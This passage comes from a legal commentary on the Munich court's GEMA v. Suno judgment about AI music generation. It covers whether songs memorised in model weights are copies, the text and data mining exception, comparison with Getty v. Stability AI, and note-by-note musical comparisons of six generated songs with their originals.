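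Carlini and colleagues used controls of this kind for language models, comparing models trained on one collection of texts with models trained on other data. Larger models reproduced more of the collection only if they had been trained on it, so general skill at predicting text could not explain the increase. Kim and colleagues write that only retraining can verify what removing a work would change, but that retraining is rarely feasible at scale. Retraining a commercial generator on millions of songs would be very expensive.

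GEMA could have run a simpler version of this test without Suno's help. It could have taken songs released after Suno had trained the two versions of its model, entered their lyrics, titles and genres just as often, and chosen the best recording for each. The model cannot have memorised those songs. If the best recordings had still resembled them, the court would have had reason to doubt its view that lyrics and chance could not explain the resemblance.

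Because Suno has the model's weights, it could have measured the probability the model assigns to the melody of "Daddy Cool" when given the lyrics, and compared this with the probabilities for similar songs outside the training data. The judges described methods like this as the way to detect memorisation when the training data are unknown, but they mention no such test by either side in their reasoning on memorisation.

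Suno asked for a court-appointed expert to examine whether the model stored the songs, but the court refused. It said that whether numbers in a model amount to a copy is a legal question. It also saw no need for an expert to show that the model does not work like a large database or that the outputs are not exact copies, because it had not assumed otherwise.

The court's refusal to appoint an expert is harder to defend on the central question of whether an output can prove what the weights contain. The judges answered this technical question from research papers that the parties had filed, several of them about text, code or images. They said Suno had not engaged sufficiently with GEMA's studies and had given no plausible alternative explanation, and that its own expert's report contained no facts to support one. Suno had offered an explanation, that the prompts narrowed the possible outputs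 and the model relied on learned patterns, but it gave no data to support this. The court could reasonably expect more from Suno, the only party with access to the model. But an expert with the same access could have run the measurements that neither side presented, so Suno has a fair argument on appeal that the court should have appointed one.

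## Whether a song held in model weights is a copy

After finding that Suno's model had memorised the six songs, the Munich court had to decide separately whether songs held in the model's weights are reproductions under copyright law. It held that they are, as it had for song lyrics in the OpenAI case, LG München I's *Endurteil v. 11.11.2025* (2025).

### Fixation and perception

Section 16 of the German Copyright Act covers reproduction by any process. It implements Article 2 of the InfoSoc Directive, which covers direct and indirect, temporary and permanent reproduction "by any means and in any form". Neither provision defines reproduction, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice defines it as any physical fixation of a work that can make the work perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly. A printed page makes a work directly perceptible, while a CD does so indirectly because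 people need a player to hear what is on it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has never stated the definition so plainly. The Munich judges found it implied in *Pelham*, a 2019 judgment about a sample from a Kraftwerk track, and stated more clearly in Advocate General Maciej Szpunar's opinion in that case.

Courts read the reproduction right broadly. LG München I cites decisions holding that a library reproduces a printed book by digitising it, and that a search engine reproduces a photograph by showing it as a thumbnail. Temporary copies can also count, even the fragments of a football broadcast that pass through a satellite decoder's memory. For Suno's model, the judges therefore had to establish only that the songs were fixed in a physical medium in Germany and that people could perceive them through that medium.

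### The servers in Germany

Suno runs its website from the United States but keeps a copy of the model on servers in Germany for its German users. These are "edge servers", which an outside company operates around the world so that users are close to one and songs start playing with little delay. Neither side disputed this.

The finding depended on this technical choice because the German reproduction right covers only copies in Germany. The choice is also why German law could apply to Suno even though it trained the model in America. Putting a finished model on another server makes a new copy of its weights and of any song they contain.

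The judges blurred this point slightly. They treated the preparation of training data, training and later use as separate phases, and assigned the copies in the model to the training phase. But Suno trained the model in the United States and stored it in Germany, and the court's order prohibits the storage. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes the infringement as storing "training data" on German servers, which is also misleading because this finding did not cover the recordings Suno had downloaded.

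In April 2026, after the hearing, Suno told the court that it no longer kept any weights in Germany. The judges disregarded this new fact because Suno raised it too late. They added that it would not have prevented an injunction, because German law presumes that an infringer will infringe again until it signs an undertaking to pay a penalty for each repetition.

Suno's statement shows that a developer could avoid this part of the ruling by serving German users from abroad and accepting a little more delay. The findings on offering the model and on its outputs would still apply, since they concern what reaches the public in Germany.

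### The comparison with MP3 and JPEG files

To explain how a song can be fixed in model weights, the judges compared the weights with file formats such as MP3. An MP3 file leaves out parts of the sound that people can hardly hear, yet the Court of Justice has treated saving music in this format as reproduction, so something can be a copy even if it loses detail. For Suno's model, the judges considered it enough that the model can use statistical information from training to generate probable sequences of tokens that recognisably reproduce the songs.

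The judges took the other comparison, to a progressive JPEG, from an article by the German scholars Pesch and Böhme. A progressive JPEG is an image file that appears on screen as a blur and then sharpens, because each pass through the file adds detail. The information about any one corner of the picture is scattered through the file. The judges used this comparison to answer Suno's argument that training breaks a song up into parameters, none of which is the song. They added that no individual parameter needs copyright protection of its own.

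The JPEG comparison is imperfect because a JPEG spreads one picture through a file that contains nothing else, whereas the same weights help to generate millions of different songs. Nobody could remove "Daddy Cool" from the model without changing anything else. A compressed archive is a closer match. Some archives hold thousands of documents and store a passage only once when several of them share it. Each document is still in the archive, so shared storage is no reason to deny that the archive contains copies.

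A more serious difference is that an MP3 player turns a file into the same music every time, while Suno's generator picks its tokens partly at random. Someone who controls the system could remove the randomness so that the same prompt always gives the same recording, but that recording might not be "Atemlos durch die Nacht".

The judges went too far when they said that full access to the parameters would make the stored song accessible repeatedly and independently of context. Somebody would still have to give the model an input, and neither party showed the court what such access would produce.

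A more useful question is where the information about the tune comes from. A pianist can play "Daddy Cool" on a piano that contains nothing of the song, because the pianist supplies every note. Similarly, someone who could dictate all of Suno's random choices might steer the generator to a song it had never learned. GEMA's testers could not control those choices and could only pick one recording out of a batch.

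Picking the closest of even 352 recordings does little to explain a long match, and the prompts contained no melody. If the likeness is as extensive as the judges found, most of the tune must have come from the weights, and the comparison with an MP3 still holds despite the randomness in the model's output.

The judges referred to "statistically probable" sequences but did not say how probable a song must be before the model counts as containing it. They quote Sesing-Wagenpfeil, a German scholar who requires the model to have a "sufficiently strong" built-in tendency towards the protected expression, which also leaves the threshold undefined. The six songs may be clear enough cases, but a developer whose model produces a recognisable chorus once in ten million attempts can't tell from this judgment whether the model is storing a copy.

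### Suno's other objections

According to Munich Regional Court I, Suno argued that weights contain only statistical relationships and general musical rules, and are therefore neutral in copyright terms. The judges replied that the right of reproduction applies regardless of technology, so it doesn't matter that a song is fixed as probabilities. Everyone remains free to use the general rules of disco, but statistics detailed enough to reproduce the verse and chorus of "Daddy Cool" contain more than those rules.

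Suno also argued that nobody can hear a song by looking at weights, and that no "parameter player" exists. The judges answered that the music generator serves as the player. The law requires that people be able to perceive the work, but they need not perceive the separate elements that store it, such as the pits on a CD.

A similar question arose over player pianos in 1908, when the US Supreme Court held that their perforated rolls were not copies of the songs because people could not read music from them. Congress gave composers a right over mechanical recordings the following year. German law avoids this problem because something can be a copy even if people can perceive the work in it only indirectly, such as by using a machine.

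The judges were less convincing about how easily people can get the songs out of the model. They wrote that GEMA's prompts had made the songs perceptible "without difficulty" and that an average user could do the same. Yet they rejected GEMA's making-available claim because a user might need up to 176 attempts. These statements can hardly both be right for "Atemlos durch die Nacht".

The judges' alternative reasoning avoids the contradiction. They held that a copy exists even if only a specialist with full access to the weights could make the work perceptible, because difficulty of access is relevant only to whether the public can reach the work. A CD in a locked safe is still a copy. The judges acknowledged that Raue disagrees in a well-known commentary on the Act.

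Suno also hired a legal expert, who argued that a copy must be a self-contained expression of the work that can be identified precisely and objectively, whatever the context. He relied on decisions of the Court of Justice, including *Levola Hengelo* (2018), in which a Dutch company claimed copyright in the taste of a spreadable cheese. The Court rejected the claim because people's experience of taste is subjective and variable, so nobody could say exactly what the protected work was.

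The Munich judges replied that this requirement determines whether a *work* exists, and does not restrict what counts as a copy of it. They noted in passing that their case concerned music, not cheese spread, and that *Levola Hengelo* itself names music as something people can identify precisely. Their reading of the decision is sound. But Suno's worry has a practical basis, because a court that can't identify the copy can't compare it with the original. The Munich judges compared the originals with the outputs instead.

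Suno also objected that EU law does not allow a court to infer from a later output what an earlier part of the system contains. It cited *FAPL/Murphy* (2011), the football case about satellite decoders. The Court of Justice held there that a court must ask whether all the fragments present at the same moment together express the author's creation. The Munich judges read this as a rule about timing that does not prohibit such inferences. They added that a decoder keeps overwriting its fragments, while the weights remain stored. If anything, *Murphy* helps GEMA, since all the weights are present at once.

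Finally, Suno argued that a copy requires a stable, addressable stored state from which anyone can retrieve the same work as often as they like. Section 16 offers some support for this, because its second paragraph mentions devices for "repeatable" playback. The judges explained that the legislature added this paragraph in 1965 to make clear that records, tapes and films were covered too. It was meant to widen the right, and the directive contains no such condition. The judges treated the likelihood of a particular output only as evidence of whether the model has memorised a song, not as a test of whether a memorised song is a copy.

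### Getty Images v. Stability AI

On 4 November 2025, before the Suno ruling, the English High Court had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Getty Images, a picture agency, had sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. *Getty vs Stability AI copyright ruling UK* (Tobitt, 2025) reported that Getty withdrew a key part of its case during the trial because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. That left a claim of secondary infringement, which concerns dealing in infringing copies rather than making them.

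Under section 27(3) of the British copyright statute, an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stability AI's model was such an article. The court accepted that an "article" can be intangible, according to Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*. But it held that an infringing copy must be a copy. According to Adde's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2026), the evidence showed that the weights had never contained or stored any infringing copies of Getty's pictures.

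Much of the difference from Munich comes from what the claimants chose to argue. GEMA argued that the songs were in the weights and brought recordings to prove it. Getty argued that the statute did not require a copy in the model at all, and never said that the weights contained its pictures, as Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025) and Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects of Gen AI* both explain. Simmons & Simmons write that the English court "found no memorisation" in Stable Diffusion, which makes the point sound more contested than it was.

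Carlini and his colleagues found 109 near-copies of training images among the outputs of an early version of Stable Diffusion. A photographer whose picture was among them could have brought an English court the same sort of proof that GEMA brought to the Munich court.

The statutes explain less of the difference, because English law also treats electronic storage of a work in any medium as reproduction. A memorised picture could therefore in principle be a copy there too. Getty's difficulty was again location. Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that the weights entered the UK only with the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion, while the web version ran on servers abroad. If Stability had kept the model on British servers, as Suno did on German ones, Getty could have tried GEMA's argument.

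The two courts reached different results, but their reasoning overlaps. The English judge held that a model is not a copy merely because its developer made copies while training it. The Munich judges did not contradict this, since they required proof that the model had memorised the songs.

The English and Munich courts disagree about near-identical outputs. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the English position is that a model may generate images almost identical to its training images without storing them. The Munich court treats a close enough match as proof of storage if neither the prompt nor chance can explain it. The Munich view is more persuasive, for the reason Carlini gives about the picture of Ann Graham Lotz. The English court had little reason to pursue this question, because Getty's case did not depend on it.

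In December 2025 the trial judge, Joanna Smith, gave Getty permission to appeal, as IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* reports. She saw "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software. The Court of Appeal listed the case for 10 November 2026, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* appeared in the week of the hearing. The appeal is about whether an infringing copy has to contain a copy of the work. It is unlikely to settle the question in GEMA's case, which is whether a model that has memorised a work contains a copy of it. That question will still be open if Getty loses. A win for Getty would go well beyond the Munich ruling, because a model could then infringe in Britain without having memorised anything.

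### The scholarly dispute

The American essay *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) makes the best-known argument for treating model weights as copies. It starts from the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, in which the newspaper alleged that ChatGPT, given the opening of an article, had continued it for hundreds of words with only scattered changes.

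Cooper and Grimmelmann say that a model has memorised a work if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that work from the model. They argue that memorisation happens during training, so a matching output is evidence that the model already contained a copy. The American statute defines copies as objects in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive it, if necessary with a machine. They conclude that, under this definition, a model is a copy of whatever it has memorised.

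The American definition is so close to the German one that Cooper and Grimmelmann's argument carries over easily. But the Munich judges cite the essay only on the facts, to show that models memorise and that chance can't explain long matches. The judges also apply a looser standard, accepting a recognisable copy where Cooper and Grimmelmann require a near-exact one. The difference may be small for a composition, because a new singer and a new arrangement can leave the melody intact, but it would matter more for a photograph or a novel.

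*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that a technical finding should not settle the legal question. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the OpenAI ruling, criticises the same Munich chamber for inferring a copy from fragments as short as a 25-word chorus. It stresses that a memorised text is not stored in a single parameter but emerges from many, together with the model's general command of language. The post warns that if courts call this a copy, they will soon be debating again whether a link is a copy.

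The objection about short fragments is weaker against the Suno ruling, because the judges relied on long, complex pieces of music. The comparison with a link fails because a link stops working when someone deletes the page it leads to, while Suno's model could still generate "Daddy Cool" if every recording of the song disappeared. The objection about general ability is harder to answer. Some of what makes an output sound like "Daddy Cool" is the general style of disco, which nobody owns, and the judges did not try to separate what the model had learned about that style from what it had retained of the song itself.

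German scholars disagreed on this question before either ruling. The Munich judges trace the view that models can contain reproductions to a 2019 article by Wandtke, and suspect that scholars disagree partly because they assume different facts about how models work. After the OpenAI ruling, Förster (2026) noted in lecture slides that some legal scholars, such as Hofmann, agreed with the court on this point.

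The Court of Justice could end the dispute for the whole EU, but may not do so soon. A Hungarian court has asked it about AI training in *Like Company v Google*, a publisher's case over the chatbot Gemini. In his opinion of 3 November, Advocate General Szpunar (2026) advised the Court to reject the training questions as hypothetical, because nothing suggests that Google trained Gemini on this publisher's articles. He discussed them anyway and concluded that training involves reproduction. His opinion does not bind the Court. If the judges follow his advice and reject the questions, they will leave the status of model weights to national courts for now.

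## Why the European exception for text and data mining did not apply

Suno argued that even if the songs in the weights counted as copies, the exception for text and data mining allowed them. The Munich judges accepted that the exception can cover AI training, but refused to apply it to the six songs for two separate reasons. They found that a song that stays in the model's weights serves no further analysis, and that Suno had not accessed the songs lawfully.

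### The exception and its conditions

The exception comes from Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive, which section 44b of the German Copyright Act puts into German law. The Act defines text and data mining as the automated analysis of digital works to gain information from them, for example about patterns, trends and correlations. Anyone may copy works for this purpose, including a company that hopes to profit from the results, on three conditions:

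- Whoever makes the copies must have lawful access to the work.
- The copies must serve text and data mining, and whoever made them must delete them once the mining no longer requires them.
- The rightsholder must not have reserved the right to mine the work. For works online, German law recognises only reservations in machine-readable form.

Research organisations have a more generous exception of their own, which rightsholders cannot opt out of.

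Anyone is free to learn the general patterns of disco by listening, but a computer has to copy the songs to learn them, and those copies would infringe copyright without an exception. LG München I explains that authors get no payment under the exception because copies made only for analysis do not affect their interest in exploiting the work.

### The three phases

To decide which copies the exception covers, the judges divided the life of an AI model into three phases. They took the division from a 2016 article by the legal scholar Gerald Spindler and from a Hamburg court's 2024 decision about the image dataset LAION.

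1. The developer collects works and converts them into machine-readable training data.
2. The developer analyses the data, adds descriptive information and trains the model.
3. People enter prompts into the finished model and receive outputs.

The judges held that section 44b can cover the copies a developer makes in the first phase, including those in a computer's working memory. They noted that the explanatory memorandum to the German provision expressly mentions machine learning. But Suno had made its first-phase copies in the United States, so they were not at issue under German law.

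The judges said that the analysis in the second phase needs no permission. If the weights hold only statistical relationships, they hold the kind of information the exception is meant to make available. But Suno's training had also put the six songs themselves into the weights.

The Suno ruling on the exception is slightly more favourable to developers than the published summary of the same chamber's OpenAI ruling. According to the editors' headnote to the OpenAI ruling, LG München I held that the exception covers copying to create training data but not copying during training. In the Suno ruling, the judges wrote that the exception applies to training in principle, and excluded only the copies that remain in the model.

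Suno's process fits the phases only roughly. Förster's slides on the OpenAI ruling place splitting data into tokens in the first phase and adding metadata in the second, while Suno attached titles and genres to the audio before making tokens. This difference in order did not affect the result, because the judges' test depends on the purpose of a copy.

### Copies that serve no further analysis

Article 4 covers copies made "for the purposes of text and data mining". Munich Regional Court I's first ground was that a song in the model's weights falls outside those words, because it does not prepare any analysis but is left over when the analysis ends.

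The judges could have made this argument stronger. During training, a developer might say that what the weights retain helps with the rest of the analysis, because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. But the copies in this case were on servers in Germany, where Suno kept the finished model to make songs for its customers. That looks like the third phase and is hard to describe as data mining. The duty to delete copies also supports the argument. GEMA argued that section 44b could never justify a permanent copy, but the judges did not mention the duty in their reasons.

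Suno replied that the exception covers copies made at any stage, including after training. It cited the explanatory memorandum to an earlier German statute, which it read as showing that the exception should permit all copies that accompany the mining. The judges answered that the earlier statute concerned only scientific research, and that the memorandum states that copying needs permission. They also questioned why a German memorandum should determine the meaning of an EU directive. This last objection is weak, because a few paragraphs earlier the judges had cited the same page of the memorandum to support their point that analysis is not a copyright matter.

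The court also refused to extend Article 4 by analogy. In EU law, an analogy requires a gap that the legislature did not intend and a comparable balance of interests. The judges were willing to assume the gap, since the legislature may not have known about memorisation. But they found the interests too different because, unlike a preparatory copy, a copy in a music generator does lasting harm to the market for a song, and the exception gives the songwriter no payment in return. They added that an analogy would make the songwriter bear all of the risk of memorisation, even though that risk arises entirely on the developer's side.

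In support, the judges cited the directive's recital 17, which describes the harm to rightsholders as minimal. The recital bases this estimate on the exception being limited to scientific research, so it is weak evidence about commercial mining under Article 4. The judges had just criticised Suno for relying on material about research. However, their argument about who should bear the risk does not depend on the recital.

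The judges acknowledged that German scholars disagree about whether section 44b covers copies inside a model. They followed Sesing-Wagenpfeil, who argues that such copies serve no further analysis. Others read the exception even more narrowly, including Tim Dornis, a law professor in Hanover, who has argued that training generative models is not text and data mining at all. The Munich court took a middle position, under which a developer may train on a song without a licence as long as the model does not retain it.

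### The Hamburg ruling on LAION

The judges relied on a ruling of the Hamburg Higher Regional Court of 10 December 2025 (5 U 104/24) for the view that the exception applies to AI training. The photographer Robert Kneschke had sued LAION, a non-profit association that published a dataset of almost six billion links to pictures, each with a description. LAION had downloaded the pictures and used software to check that the descriptions matched them. One of the pictures was Kneschke's, which LAION had downloaded as a preview from a stock agency's website.

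Kneschke lost both at first instance and on appeal. The appeal court held that both the general exception and the one for research covered the download. The agency's terms of use prohibited automated access, but they were written in ordinary English, and the court was not convinced that software in 2021 could have recognised the prohibition as a reservation of rights.

The Hamburg and Munich rulings are compatible because LAION's download belongs to the first phase. LAION copied a picture to analyse it and had no use for the copy after the comparison. It was not accused of storing the picture in a model, and other organisations trained image generators on the dataset. Under the Munich court's reasoning, LAION could lawfully copy a photograph for its dataset, but a company whose generator memorised the same photograph would infringe if it kept that generator on German servers.

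The cases also differ in how the defendants obtained the works. The agency showed its preview pictures openly, and LAION did not have to bypass a technical barrier to download one.

### Lawful access

The Munich court's second ground was that Suno had obtained the songs by circumventing YouTube's rolling cipher. The judges said a work is lawfully accessible if it is freely available on the internet or the user has a licence that gives access. The exception does not apply to someone who has unlawfully overcome a barrier.

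Suno can object that the statute requires the *work* to be lawfully accessible, and anyone could play "Rasputin" on YouTube. The judges answered that YouTube gave access only for listening and watching. But mining always requires a copy, so if permission to listen never includes permission to copy, the exception would cover little of what people can stream.

The directive provides a better answer than the judges did. Under it, the EU's general rule for conflicts between exceptions and technical protection also covers text and data mining. That rule requires rightsholders to give people who benefit from an exception the means to use it, and member states must step in if they do not. Someone who wants to copy can therefore demand access but may not break the protection without asking, and Suno never claimed to have asked.

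Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* describes the court's two grounds as distinct but reinforcing. Another developer that buys its recordings, or gets them from a label, has lawful access, so the second ground would not apply to it. It would still have no defence under the first ground if its model memorised a song.

### If memorisation cannot be prevented

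The judges also wrote that the exception does not cover training on protected works if the state of the art offers no way to prevent memorisation. That statement goes well beyond the six songs. In support, they cited Pesch's commentary on section 44b.

The result did not depend on this sentence. The judges had already refused the exception for the copies at issue, Suno had done its training in the United States, and the judges made no finding on whether memorisation can be prevented. An appeal court could therefore uphold the whole judgment without agreeing with the sentence.

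Taken literally, the sentence would be severe. Suppose a developer trains a model on a million songs, the model memorises ten, and nobody knows how to prevent that. The exception would not cover training on the other 999,990 either, however few songs the model had memorised. This is hard to reconcile with the court's own statement that the exception applies to training in principle. The literal reading would also perversely deny the exception to a developer who had done everything possible, while one who could have prevented memorisation but didn't might keep the exception for the remaining songs, because the sentence covers only unavoidable memorisation.

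The sentence makes more sense as a reply to the excuse that memorisation is unavoidable. On this reading, a developer cannot use that excuse to defend a memorised song, and must either license the song or keep it out of the training data. This fits the context, since the judges go on to answer Suno's complaint that they were restricting a lawful business model. But complying is difficult, because a developer finds out which songs a model has memorised only after training it. The safest course would be to license the hits, which are the most likely to be memorised, and to test the model before release.

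Removing duplicates from the training data reduces memorisation. Differential privacy mathematically guarantees a limit on how much any one training example can influence the weights, but it usually makes the model worse. The guarantee also weakens when a song appears in hundreds of different uploads. Suno pointed to its filters, which block well-known lyrics in prompts. GEMA replied that filters affect only the model's output and do not change what its weights contain.

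Suno argued that such a narrow exception would hold back innovation and violate fundamental rights. The judges agreed that the directive is meant to promote new technology and must be open to future developments. For that reason, they read the exception as covering AI training, but they held that its wording was too clear to extend it to copies that stay in the model.

Suno invoked its fundamental right to conduct a business and its users' freedom of information and of the arts. The judges weighed these against the protection of intellectual property in Article 17(2) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. They said that users' interests could count only indirectly in a dispute between GEMA and Suno, that users could turn to other generators that were licensed or did not infringe, and that Suno could take a licence itself.

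They went too far in saying that neither EU nor German law provides for a business model in which a company uses other people's property for its own profit without paying. Article 4 allows this, within limits, when a company copies works to assemble a training set. Their point about licences is better, although it assumes that a developer can license the music it needs on terms it can afford.

### The AI Act

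Suno also relied on Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rightsholders' reservations against text and data mining, and to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Suno argued that these duties make sense only if a provider can sell a model in the EU without having licensed everything in its training data. In its view, a provider that publishes the summary has done all that copyright law requires.

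The first half of this argument is sound, because nobody would need a policy for respecting reservations if all training on protected works required a licence. But this shows only that some training is lawful without a licence, which the judges accepted, and not that a model may retain a song.

The judges rejected the second half of Suno's argument. The AI Act refers to the copyright exception without defining its scope, and recital 108 says the Act does not affect copyright enforcement. The summary of training content is meant to help rightsholders enforce their rights, so it would be strange if publishing one took those rights away. Suno also relied on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, but the code states that following it "does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright".

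The German text of LG München I's judgment also notes that Article 53 took effect on 2 August 2025, after the infringements. The judges did not discuss whether a model that only makes music counts as a general-purpose model.

### Reservations of rights

The two sides also argued at length about whether anyone had validly reserved the right to mine the six songs. The court left this undecided because the exception failed for other reasons.

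GEMA had published a reservation for its whole repertoire in the legal notice on its website. It had also relied on a general reservation in its case against OpenAI, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that reports on media law. Suno objected that the notice was not machine-readable and was in the wrong place. A program can collect songs from YouTube without visiting GEMA's website, and it could not identify there which recordings the notice covers.

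GEMA therefore argued that YouTube had made a reservation too, in three ways:

- Its robots.txt file, which tells automated programs which parts of a site they should not visit, excluded crawlers.
- Its terms of use prohibited scraping, the automated collection of data from the site.
- The rolling cipher amounted to a machine-readable reservation.

Suno answered that the robots.txt file lacked the relevant command, which concerned file downloads, until at least June 2025. Suno had finished collecting the songs a year earlier. It added that YouTube holds only a non-exclusive licence to the music and cannot reserve rights that belong to somebody else. GEMA said its licence terms required licensees to declare the reservation, but Suno said the tariff GEMA cited covered only livestreams and scheduled streams.

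The parties also disagreed about the burden of proof. GEMA wanted Suno to show where it had obtained each song and that the source had no reservation. Suno said GEMA had to prove that each song had a valid reservation when it was downloaded.

The Hamburg ruling would not settle these points. The court judged ordinary-language terms by what software could read in 2021, but Suno collected the songs in 2023 and 2024, when language models could already find a prohibition in a website's terms. The later date helps GEMA's argument about YouTube's terms, but not its argument about its own notice, which was on a different website.

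Under the Munich ruling, songwriters can object to a memorised copy of their song in a model's weights even if they never reserved their rights. A reservation is still decisive for music that a developer copies in Germany, with lawful access, to train a model that does not retain it. Most songs in a training set may well fall into this group, and their writers still do not know whether a notice on GEMA's website protects them.

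## The generated songs and who is liable for them

GEMA's last claims concerned six recordings generated with Suno. To win them, GEMA had to show that each recording contained protected music from the original song, and that Suno, rather than the person who typed the prompt, was responsible for it.

The judges had already found all six originals creative enough for copyright protection. The remaining musical question was whether a listener can recognise their creative elements in the outputs. LG München I again answered mainly by ear, with the help of printed scores, and again refused to appoint an expert. This time it applied the standard of an average listener, and the judges counted themselves in that group too.

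### The test for recognisability

Under German law, a copy can infringe without being exact, because authors also control altered versions of their work. A new piece falls outside that control only if it differs enough from the original that nobody can recognise the original's creative elements in it.

The judges took the details of the test from *Mio*, a December 2025 decision of the Court of Justice of the European Union about furniture. Under *Mio*, a court has to identify the creative elements of the original and ask whether they recognisably reappear in the other work. The overall impression of the two works is not decisive, and taking a small part is enough if that part is creative in itself. Suno therefore could not defend an output by listing the elements of the original song that were missing from it.

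Suno could still argue about which parts of a song were creative. Its expert found originality in the introduction of "Forever Young" and in the trumpet melody at its end, and Suno argued that neither appears in the output. If those had been the only creative parts, Suno would have won on that song. But the judges found the creativity mainly in the sung melody, which the output contains.

Judging the songs by ear had a drawback because the outputs contain the original lyrics, which GEMA's testers had entered. Many Germans know these lyrics by heart, and hearing them brings the song to mind whatever the tune. The judges did not explain how they kept the lyrics from influencing what they heard. Playing both melodies on a piano would have solved the problem. The scores help because they show the notes without the words, and Suno's transcriptions differed from those of GEMA's expert only in places.

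### "Forever Young"

The comparison is easiest to follow in "Forever Young", whose verse is built on falling thirds. A third is the distance between two notes two steps apart in the scale, such as G and E. The melody falls from G to E across bars 2 and 3, from F to D across bars 4 and 5, and from E to C across bars 6 and 7. Each pair starts one step lower than the one before. Then the melody drops another third, from C to A.

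The last chord of the verse is G major, so a listener expects the melody to finish on G, but it finishes on A. Together with the E and C before it, the A outlines an A minor chord that never resolves, and the verse sounds unfinished. The judges called this a "melodic question mark".

The output has the same falling thirds and unfinished ending. The judges found one different note in the verse melody, in the fourth bar. The chords differ slightly more. At the end of the verse, the original plays A minor before G major, while the output goes straight to G major. Elsewhere, the output has a blurred D major chord where the original has D minor. The judges thought listeners would hardly notice either change under an identical melody.

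In the chorus, the melodies of the original and the output both reach a new top note and then descend through G, E and C, the notes of the C major chord. Near the end of one phrase, the original falls to A while the output stays on C. Both notes belong to the F major chord underneath.

The most audible difference is that the output doubles the beat, so the original sounds calmer and more like a ballad. The output's introduction is also twice as long, and each section starts about 15 seconds later. The output lacks the original's trumpet solo at the end but has a different trumpet melody of about 20 seconds after the first chorus. Suno argued that this trumpet melody varied the singing in the chorus. The judges could not follow this argument because the trumpet and the singing never overlap.

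Suno also pointed out that the verses of Cat Stevens's "Wild World" descend too. Anyone may write a descending melody or use falling thirds, but a model that had learned only how synth-pop ballads usually go would be unlikely to put the same thirds in the same bars and then stop on the same unexpected note. GEMA's testers had made only 24 recordings for this song, so a match this long and close is very unlikely to be chance. It supports the court's finding that the model had memorised the song.

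### "Rasputin" and "Kâtibim"

"Rasputin" is more difficult because the songwriters did not create everything in its verse. The second part of the verse clearly resembles the Turkish folk tune "Kâtibim", and the first part has some similar melodic passages. But the judges found that the first part also has features of its own, such as a dotted rhythm in the first bar and a falling phrase in the fifth. The chorus is entirely new.

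A court comparing the output with "Rasputin" should therefore concentrate on the chorus and on the places where the verse departs from "Kâtibim". The judgment prints the original, the output and the folk tune one above another, but the judges write little about the verse melody beyond noting that its rhythm is identical. They do not explain whether the output follows "Rasputin" where that song differs from "Kâtibim".

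The output differs most from the original in the chorus. The original changes from B minor to B major, while the output changes to D major, which the judges called harmonically weaker. Both melodies open with repeated notes and then descend, but only some of their notes coincide. The judges described the output's melody as a lower second voice, like one a backing singer might add. They held that the original was still recognisable because the identical rhythm made up for the differences in melody.

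That reasoning is weak, because the lyrics influence rhythm more than any other musical element. GEMA's testers had supplied the words of "Rasputin", so the prompt may account for much of the shared rhythm. The judges also relied on the contrast between a folk-like verse and a bluesy chorus in a major key. That contrast, described so generally, is closer to an idea, which anyone may use, than to a particular piece of music.

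The finding may still be right. A line that fits beneath the original melody as a second voice is closely related to it, and the model may have learned such a line from backing vocals on a recording. The judges did not consider this. They called the output a simplified version of the song, although they noted that it largely lacks the drums, strings and balalaika. Of the six comparisons, this one would have benefited most from an independent expert.

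### The chorus of "Mambo No. 5"

The chorus of Lou Bega's "Mambo No. 5" combines a riff from Pérez Prado's original with a new vocal part that lists women's names. The riff repeats in a loop, with saxophones playing it in octaves.

Suno's expert had written that bass lines in octaves are standard in Cuban piano music and that the riff's rhythm comes from ordinary mambo accompaniments. The judges reasoned that if Lubega and Pletschacher had borrowed only generic material from Prado, the chorus was a work of its own and not an adaptation of his. This helped GEMA because Prado's successor had not signed the agreement giving GEMA the AI rights. The judges added that the result would be the same if the chorus were an adaptation, because adapters can grant rights in what they have added without the original author's consent.

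The judges were rather generous to the new vocal part, which is essentially one two-bar phrase and two variants of it. The phrase keeps returning to C and B flat while the chord beneath changes, so the same notes sound different each time. The judges saw a deliberate rhetorical effect in this repetition. That fairly describes why the chorus works, but a court that finds so much creativity in a short repeated phrase could have been less quick to call Prado's riff generic. Suno's expert did credit the vocal melody with a low degree of originality.

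The output begins the phrase with the same run of five quick notes and keeps returning to the same place. A few notes at the start of phrases differ. Sometimes the output has C flat instead of C, which the judges thought sounded at most like a singer slightly out of tune. The output lacks the Prado samples, but GEMA had claimed no rights in them.

A simple phrase like this is easier to match by accident than the verse of "Forever Young", and a list of names in a regular metre suggests much of the rhythm. But GEMA's testers needed only eight recordings to find the match.

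### The other three songs

The match is closest in the verse of "Big in Japan", where the judges found that every note of the output corresponds to one in the original. The output has a simpler section before the chorus and far less refined synthesiser riffs.

In the output for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", the chorus melody is almost identical to the original, and the key and tempo are the same, although the prompt specified neither key nor tempo. The melody is much better evidence than the key, which means little by itself because GEMA chose from 352 recordings. If all twelve major keys were equally likely, about 29 of those recordings would be in any given key.

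"Daddy Cool" is less clear. The judges wrote that the other five outputs take over so much of the melody and composition that no doubt remains, but of "Daddy Cool" they said only that its original elements are recognisable too. The output keeps most of the vocal melody and the exchange between the low voice and the chorus singers, but it simplifies the bass riff, changes some chords and only roughly follows the string parts. The string parts matter because Suno's expert had found the clearest originality in them and very little in the singing.

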